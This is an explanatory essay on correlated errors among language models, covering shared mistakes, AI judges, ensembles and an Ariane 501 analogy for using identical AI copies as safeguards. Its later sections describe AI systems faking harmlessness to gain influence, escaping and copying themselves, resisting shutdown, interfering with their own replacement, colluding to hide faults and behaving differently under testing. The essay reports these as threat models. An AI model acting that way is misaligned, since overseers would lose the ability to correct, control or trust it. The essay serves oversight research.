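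### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether models' mistakes are related by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It uses published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models on standard tests. Helm, from Stanford University, covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

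Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would match 33% of the time if they picked at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are closer to the truth than others.

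They then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models adds to its agreement. On Helm, a shared developer added 2.2 percentage points, while accuracy one standard deviation above average in both models added 13.5. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added 7.6 points, a shared developer 6.6, and the same above-average accuracy 5.0. On both leaderboards, accurate models from different developers still made similar mistakes.

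Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

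Both studies used models that are now old. The first included Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, and the second included Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

### Judges that share the error

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. A judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to accept it. Kim and colleagues showed this by grading models' answers against the judge's own answers instead of the correct ones.

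Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on everything else, so both are wrong on 20 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct, and the weaker model scores 72% instead of 60%. A stronger model scores too low. If it is right on the judge's 80 questions and on 15 more, the judge marks those 15 wrong. The judge also marks three wrong answers as correct because it shares those errors, so the stronger model scores 83% instead of 95%.

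Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a small model of its own family, Qwen2.5-7B, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

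More recent judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. By the effective-number formula, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and was 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so changing the provider made little difference.

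### Forecasts of real events

The shared part of an error is harder to measure in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models, to give probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that they were in effect "a single oracle with noise".

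The number does not support so strong a conclusion. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The same outcome therefore enters every model's error. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters ignore the questions and give random forecasts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors have a correlation of

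0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 that of the forecasts. These forecasters share no beliefs at all, yet their correlation is higher than the models'.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. The average of their forecasts is still 11 points too high.

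### Why separately trained models err alike

Several things could explain why different models make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may pick up the same errors and gaps. Developers also use similar methods, including further training on human ratings of answers, and nearly all use the same basic design, the transformer. The test could also be the cause, if some questions are very hard or have wrong answers in the key.

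Hard questions seem to explain only a small part of the overlap in the models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. A majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently, but it was right only 72% of the time. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained between 7% and 14% of this gap. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty and found almost no change on one test and a small drop on another. Both adjustments rely on what people or weaker models find hard, so they could miss questions that are hard specifically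 for strong models.

Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem, especially in tests of very accurate models. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and two judges make independent errors on 5% of the pairs. Each judge will then appear to err on 7.7%, close to the rate of the three leading judges above. Their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.33, even though their real errors are independent. For weak judges with an apparent error rate of 37%, the same faulty labels would produce a correlation of only 0.01.

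When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But these figures are for their weaker judges, for which the calculation predicts little effect. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the 0.56 correlation for the leading judges, but we can't tell how much without knowing how many labels are wrong.

The studies are less informative about training. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They also found signs that using Mamba instead of the transformer may not be enough to make models differ. Hossain and colleagues briefly trained three small models on preferences, and the models' errors became slightly less correlated. None of these researchers varied the training text while keeping everything else the same, so its role remains a reasonable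 guess. Models from the same developer usually share both training text and methods, and the leaderboard data cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Votes that lose to their best member

A majority vote gives every model equal weight, so two weaker models can outvote the best one. Suppose one model is wrong on 10 of 100 questions and two others are wrong on 20 each. If the two weaker models are wrong on the same 20 questions, the vote is wrong on all 20, twice as many as the best model alone. If no two models are ever wrong on the same question, the vote is right on all 100.

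A majority vote can do worse than its average member. If three models each get 20 questions wrong and always fail together, the vote is also wrong on 20 questions. But if exactly two models are wrong each time, their 60 errors are spread over 30 questions, and the vote is wrong on all 30. Something like this probably happened when Hossain and colleagues tested their three leading judges on pairs of responses that differed in safety. The judges were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

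In a recent test on law, a vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave the models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 around 86%. The vote reached 84.3%. When models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so similar ability seems to have affected agreement more than a shared developer did.

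At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so Manrique and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the models collectively know the answers. A few of the hardest questions also depended on a document the models did not have or on a recent ruling, and one contained a mistake.

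The vote looks more useful to a buyer who doesn't know which model is best. The 15 models answered 74.6% of questions correctly on average, so the vote beat a model picked at random by about ten percentage points. But if 15 models of that accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Other tests gave mixed results. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark for bioengineering, found no gain from combining the three most accurate models and a small gain from combining five. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about pictures. On 2.5% of questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, and the wrong answers that won the vote came from one family of models, which supplied five of the 17. Kohli repeated the sentence test on two other sets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, where the vote did clearly worse than the best model.

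| Test | Models | Best single model | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sentence pairs, first set (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choice of explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Bioengineering | 3 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Bioengineering | 5 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| Questions about pictures | 17 | 86.3% | 86.7% |

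In each case the researchers chose the best model by its score on the same test, which gives it a slight advantage. Giving accurate models more weight did not solve the problem either. The established methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of what the vote had lost through shared errors, even when given the correct answers.

### Choosing models that differ

Averaging probabilities is safer than voting because the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. The gap between these two errors equals the variance of the forecasts. For example, if two models gave 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower than that average but higher than the better model's 0.04.

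Forecasts that differ more therefore help more, if they are about equally good. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They could choose among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had trained for forecasting. The best team had two forecasts from their own model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

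Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Without it, the best possible team scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% earn 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. The evidence is weak because the researchers chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions. They also had only three forecasts from each model, so they could not compare the mixed team with five forecasts from one model.

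Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that choosing the most accurate models for a team is the best strategy if their errors are independent, but can fail otherwise. Their alternative starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers give the most information about the right answer beyond what the team already provides. They used separate questions to choose the team and to test it.

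On medical questions, errors had a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models of different families. In theory, this difference has a large effect on the error rate of a vote. For models that are right 80% of the time, Li and Hai's formula for an unlimited number of voters, which Turkmen and colleagues also derived, gives an error rate of about 17% at a correlation of 0.75 and about 10% at 0.45.

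The actual gain was much smaller. The method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and this group was wrong on 16.3% of the test questions. A group of the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, was wrong on 17.0%, about the same as GPT-5-chat alone. The models from other families made different errors, but they were also less accurate, which cancelled most of the benefit.

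Choosing models only for their differences works badly because it can bring in inaccurate ones. A rival method that penalised similar answers soon added models with an accuracy of about 66%, and its teams did worse than the five most accurate models. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with five weaker ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On the first test, however, the mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The mixed group did better on the safety test, with 71.3% against 68.0%, where the leading judges had little advantage in accuracy.

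Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, studied systems in which one model is given the answers of several others and writes the final one. In such systems, the best choice of models also depends on the final model's existing knowledge, so a model that is weak on its own can be the most useful addition. They recommend testing combinations on a few hundred questions with known answers. Their experiments used older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

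### What a second model adds

A buyer with two models cannot hold a majority vote, but can have a person check every case where they disagree. The correlation of 0.56 between the leading judges gives a rough idea of what this achieves. If each judge is wrong on 8% of decisions, the probability that both are wrong is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048

The second judge exposes about 40% of the first one's errors, which reduces unnoticed errors from 8% to 4.8% of all decisions. A person would have to check about 6.5% of decisions. If the two judges' errors were independent, only 0.64% of decisions would contain an unnoticed error. The protection is better than the 4.8% figure suggests if some of the shared errors are really mistakes in the labels.

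Further models add less and less. In Kohli's panel, five judges were worth 1.96 independent ones on average, and all nine were worth 2.18.

The developers' names are a poor guide to how much protection a pair of models offers. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A buyer can measure the overlap on questions with known answers, but needs many such questions if the models are accurate. With the error rates above, 100 questions would produce only about five shared errors, too few for a precise estimate.

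## How far the comparison between Ariane 501 and AI copies holds

Flight 501 suggests an argument against using several copies of one AI model to catch its mistakes:

1. The copies share whatever faults training left in the model.
2. An input that triggers such a fault reaches all of them.
3. They respond to it in the same way.
4. Therefore, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer or action is safe.

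### Shared faults, shared inputs and agreement

Copies of an AI model have exactly the same weights, so the claim about shared faults applies to them at least as strongly as it did to the rocket. But the faults are harder to find in a model. The Ariane investigators could point to one unprotected line of code, while the cause of a model's false outputs or bad behavior is spread over billions of weights that no programmer wrote.

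Many more than two systems may share such a fault. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but copying one is easy, so a developer can spread the training cost over millions of copies. They expect many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to run on a small number of similar models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this as normal, because standard parts are predictable and easy to maintain. The Ariane programme kept the alignment function running for much the same reason.

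How people use the copies determines whether a trigger reaches all of them. Copies that vote on one question or review one document all receive the same text, just as both inertial units measured the same motion. Copies that work for different customers usually receive different text, so an oddly worded contract that triggers a fault in one copy will not affect another that is writing a program elsewhere. These copies share a trigger only if the same event changes what they all receive, such as a market crash or a change to a website they all use. The comparison with Ariane is therefore closest when a developer uses copies to check each other.

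Agreement between identical units has some value. Until the overflow, matching figures from the two inertial units were good evidence that neither had a broken gyroscope, but not evidence about the size of BH. Similarly, a second AI copy's approval is less informative the more often that copy misses what the first one missed.

Suppose that 10% of proposed actions are dangerous, and that a copy approves every safe action and 20% of the dangerous ones. After one approval, the probability that an action is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.2% (0.02 / 0.92). If a second copy made independent mistakes, its approval would lower the probability to 0.4%. If it instead approved 80% of the dangerous actions that the first copy approved, its approval would lower the probability only to 1.7%.

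The failures on Ariane 501 were easier to detect than most AI errors because each inertial unit reported its own failure, although the main computer misread one of the reports. A wrong answer from an AI model usually looks like a right one, and it is more convincing when several copies give it.

### Where AI copies may do better

Both inertial units were certain to stop once the horizontal bias (BH) exceeded its limit. An AI copy may approve a dangerous action in one response and object to it in the next, although measured correlations show that on some tasks its responses contain nearly the same errors.

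A system can exploit this variation by stopping whenever any copy objects, instead of taking a majority vote. If a model misses a particular danger in half of its draws, ten copies will all miss it only once in 1,024 times (0.5¹⁰). Adding copies does not help if the model misses the danger every time. Stopping at any objection also produces more false alarms. If each copy wrongly objects to 2% of safe actions, independently of the others, ten copies will block 18% of them.

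Stopping on a single objection makes sense only if the system can safely stop. An AI agent about to delete a database can usually wait for a person to review the request, whereas a rocket in flight has to keep steering. This may be the most useful difference between the two cases, though it disappears when waiting is also dangerous for the agent, such as during a cyberattack.

Developers can also give copies opposed tasks. In a proposal by Irving and colleagues (2018), two AI systems argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Unlike in the debates where copies read each other's answers and revise their own, each side gains by exposing the other's errors. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the method assumes arguing for a truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. Other researchers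 have proved that, under idealised assumptions, honest arguments can win even against a much stronger opponent.

Giving copies of an AI opposed tasks, such as arguing two sides of a debate, cannot supply a fact that is missing from their weights. The judge is another weak point. Dung and Mai doubt that a gorilla could judge a debate between humans, and they think people might be similarly unable to judge one between sufficiently capable AIs.

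Checking an answer may also be easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. A copy that often writes faulty programs may still be able to run one and notice that the result is wrong. This helps less with a question such as whether a company's ten-year plan is wise, where judging an answer may be as hard as giving one.

### Where AI copies may do worse

An attacker can search for inputs that make an AI model fail, whereas nobody chose Ariane 5's trajectory to make BH overflow. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence of safety against an attacker. Suppose that one input in a million triggers a fault. A company that sends the model 1,000 ordinary requests a day will trigger it about once every three years, while an attacker who tries a million inputs a day will trigger it about once a day. If every safeguard is a copy of the same model, an input that gets past one will probably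 get past the rest.

An AI model also does not come with a list of the conditions it was built for. Lions thought that such a list should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and recommended (R4) that reviewers see all the restrictions on a device's use. This was feasible for the inertial unit because the limit on BH followed from the code. Nobody can read comparable limits from a model's weights, and Dung and Mai note that researchers do not understand well how a model will generalize to situations unlike its training.

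Hammond and colleagues recommend documents that would fill part of the gap. Developers can publish "model cards" describing individual models, and "ecosystem graphs" that record which products depend on which models and data. A buyer could learn from such a graph that two apparently separate safeguards use the same model, but not which inputs will make both fail.

The number of copies matters as well. Suppose that 10,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten will fail each day, and more than 50 will practically never fail on the same day. If a shared trigger causes all the failures, all 10,000 copies will fail together on about one day in 1,000, and none will fail on the other days. The daily average is the same, but people who can repair ten systems a day may be unable to cope with 10,000 at once. The long period without failures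 would also look like proof of reliability, as the successful Ariane 4 flights did.

AI copies often pass work to each other, which the inertial units did not do. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the same model answered factual questions about the articles. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of this loss is unsurprising, since a humorous version for teenagers will leave things out.

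Harmful inputs can spread in the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024), in which a single manipulated image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, it passes a million after 20 steps. Copies might also cooperate to hide a fault from the people who rely on them, which two inertial units could not do.

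### Failures across a whole society

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what shared failures could do once AI runs much of the economy and government. He worried that training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such systems would do well in training and in their first jobs, because being useful and looking harmless is a good way to gain influence while people are in control.

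In this scenario, some systems fail badly from time to time and people respond. But if people become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the larger danger. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts society, and a few automated systems fail. Their failures make conditions even more unusual for the others, which fail in turn. Christiano thought society would eventually become unable to recover from such a "correlated automation failure".

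Christiano's scenario begins like Flight 501, with new conditions taking many systems outside the range in which they had worked. The failures then cascade, unlike the failure on the rocket. The systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from the catastrophe than from good behaviour, whereas the overflow served no purpose. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and admitted that any precise picture of a catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

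The time between failures matters for AI copies, as it did on the rocket. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) imagined one AI agent escaping from its developer and copying itself onto other computers, followed by an unconnected agent doing the same elsewhere. People may have the first escape under control before the second happens if the two are six months apart, but they may not if the gap is only a few days. Carlsmith thought it highly unlikely that all AI agents would seek power at the same moment without coordinating. But a shared crisis could give many of them the same opportunity at about the same time, and one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to try.

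Hammond and colleagues recommend using different underlying models, watching for agents that behave alike, and introducing updates gradually. These precautions would make such failures less simultaneous. If a developer first gives an update to 1% of 10,000 copies, a fault that shows itself within a day will affect 100 of them instead of all. Gradual release does not protect against a fault that stays dormant until some later event, because by then every copy will have the update.

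### Safeguards that overlap in part

Developers can use several kinds of safeguard, not just copies, so that one may catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai examined whether alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system behave as people intend, would fail for different reasons.

The case for a backup inertial unit rests on multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. By the same calculation, ten techniques that each fail independently with probability 0.1 would all fail together only once in ten billion times.

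Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in AI capability, models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Another is cost, since developers may not use a technique that is expensive or makes their models less capable. They counted a condition against a technique if it created a non-negligible chance of failure:

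| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two systems argue opposite sides before a judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
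| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter activity inside a model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from the results | 2 |

The three techniques at the top can fail under the same five conditions, so using all three adds much less protection than three independent techniques would. They also take the least extra effort, because they fit the way developers already train models. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, that a model may generalize dangerously from its alignment training to new situations. Six of the seven techniques have this weakness.

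The counts are rough. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and when explaining iterated amplification they mention two risks, one of them deception, that they do not count against it in their table. Two techniques that share a condition also won't necessarily fail together whenever it occurs. If each fails in a fifth of such cases, independently of the other, both will fail in only 4% of them. But the techniques may also share weaknesses that are not on the list.

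A partial overlap in failures reduces the value of extra safeguards but does not remove it. Suppose each of ten techniques fails with probability 0.1, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that defeats all ten at once. Under the beta-factor model, the probability that all ten fail is then about 0.01. This is a hundred million times higher than if the techniques failed independently, but still ten times lower than for a single technique.

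Partial overlap also affects which safeguard to add next. Suppose the first misses 10% of dangerous actions. Adding a second that also misses 10%, including 90% of the actions the first missed, leaves 9% undetected. Adding one that misses 30%, independently of the first, leaves only 3%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that research should often favour techniques that fail for different reasons, even if they fail more often.

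The techniques have to work together, though, and nobody has shown that debate and representation engineering can be combined in a highly capable general-purpose model. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. If models trained by the usual methods began to resist being switched off, developers could change to a method that makes this less likely. The Space Shuttle's backup program served a similar purpose, but it was ready to take over in flight, whereas a new training method could take a long time to put into use.

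### Second chances

The software flaw behind the overflow did no harm on Ariane 4, destroyed the first Ariane 5 and was fixed before the second flew. The programme could try again after losing Flight 501 because it still had the people, factories and money to build another rocket.

Investigators had to recover part of the evidence from a swamp. The inquiry board therefore recommended (R7) sending more data to the ground when any component fails, and ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists better telemetry collection among the planned improvements.

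An AI developer is usually better placed in these respects. It can keep records of what every copy received and produced, rerun the same model on the same input, and replace the model everywhere without building anything new.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) argues that this advantage would be lost in a serious failure of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He reasons that if such a system turned against humanity, nobody would be left to repair it, so people can learn only from systems too weak to cause that outcome. In his view, a method that works on weak systems must then work the first time on a powerful one, under conditions that no safe experiment can fully reproduce.

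Yudkowsky supports this with the loss of two space probes. NASA's Mars Observer disappeared in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, propellant vapours leaked past a valve, accumulated during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those months in space. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, but in November 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, so it could receive no further updates. An AI developer's ability to replace a model could fail in a similar way if the model could interfere with the replacement.

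Critics object that weaker systems will reveal many of the faults first. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that there will be a first critical try, but expected experiments and earlier failures to teach researchers a great deal. Sam Marks, whom a reader quotes in the discussion of Yudkowsky's article, argues that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to catch and study the behaviour. Carlsmith adds that engineers sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time, as with the Moon landing, after practising on similar but less dangerous tasks.

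Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn something from earlier systems, so the disagreement is about how much of it will still apply to later ones. The Ariane case supports both sides. Dozens of Ariane 4 flights did not reveal the fault, but a ground test with Ariane 5's trajectory would have.

A series of intermediate rockets would not necessarily have exposed the overflow either. If BH grew in proportion to a rocket's horizontal speed and to the time since lift-off, it would have reached 1.35 times its limit on Ariane 5 by the end of the alignment function, and about 0.27 times on Ariane 4. A rocket with 40% of Ariane 5's horizontal speed would have reached 0.54 times the limit, and one with 60% would have reached 0.81, so the overflow would not have occurred on either. Engineers would have noticed BH approaching its limit only if they had recorded its value as well as whether each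 flight succeeded.

Weaker AI models can give the same kind of warning if a fault grows gradually and researchers measure it, for example by tracking how often successive models try to deceive their testers. They give no warning if the fault appears only above some level of ability. The hardest case for the critics is a model that behaves well because it is too weak to gain from behaving badly. As Yudkowsky puts it, lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you could trust them with a billion. A capable model's behaviour might also depend on whether anyone is testing it, which was not true of BH.

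Carlsmith suggests avoiding part of the problem by making sure that no single AI system could ever take over, however badly it behaved. But people may need other powerful AI systems to hold it in check, and copies of the same model would be a poor choice because they would share whatever fault made the first one dangerous.
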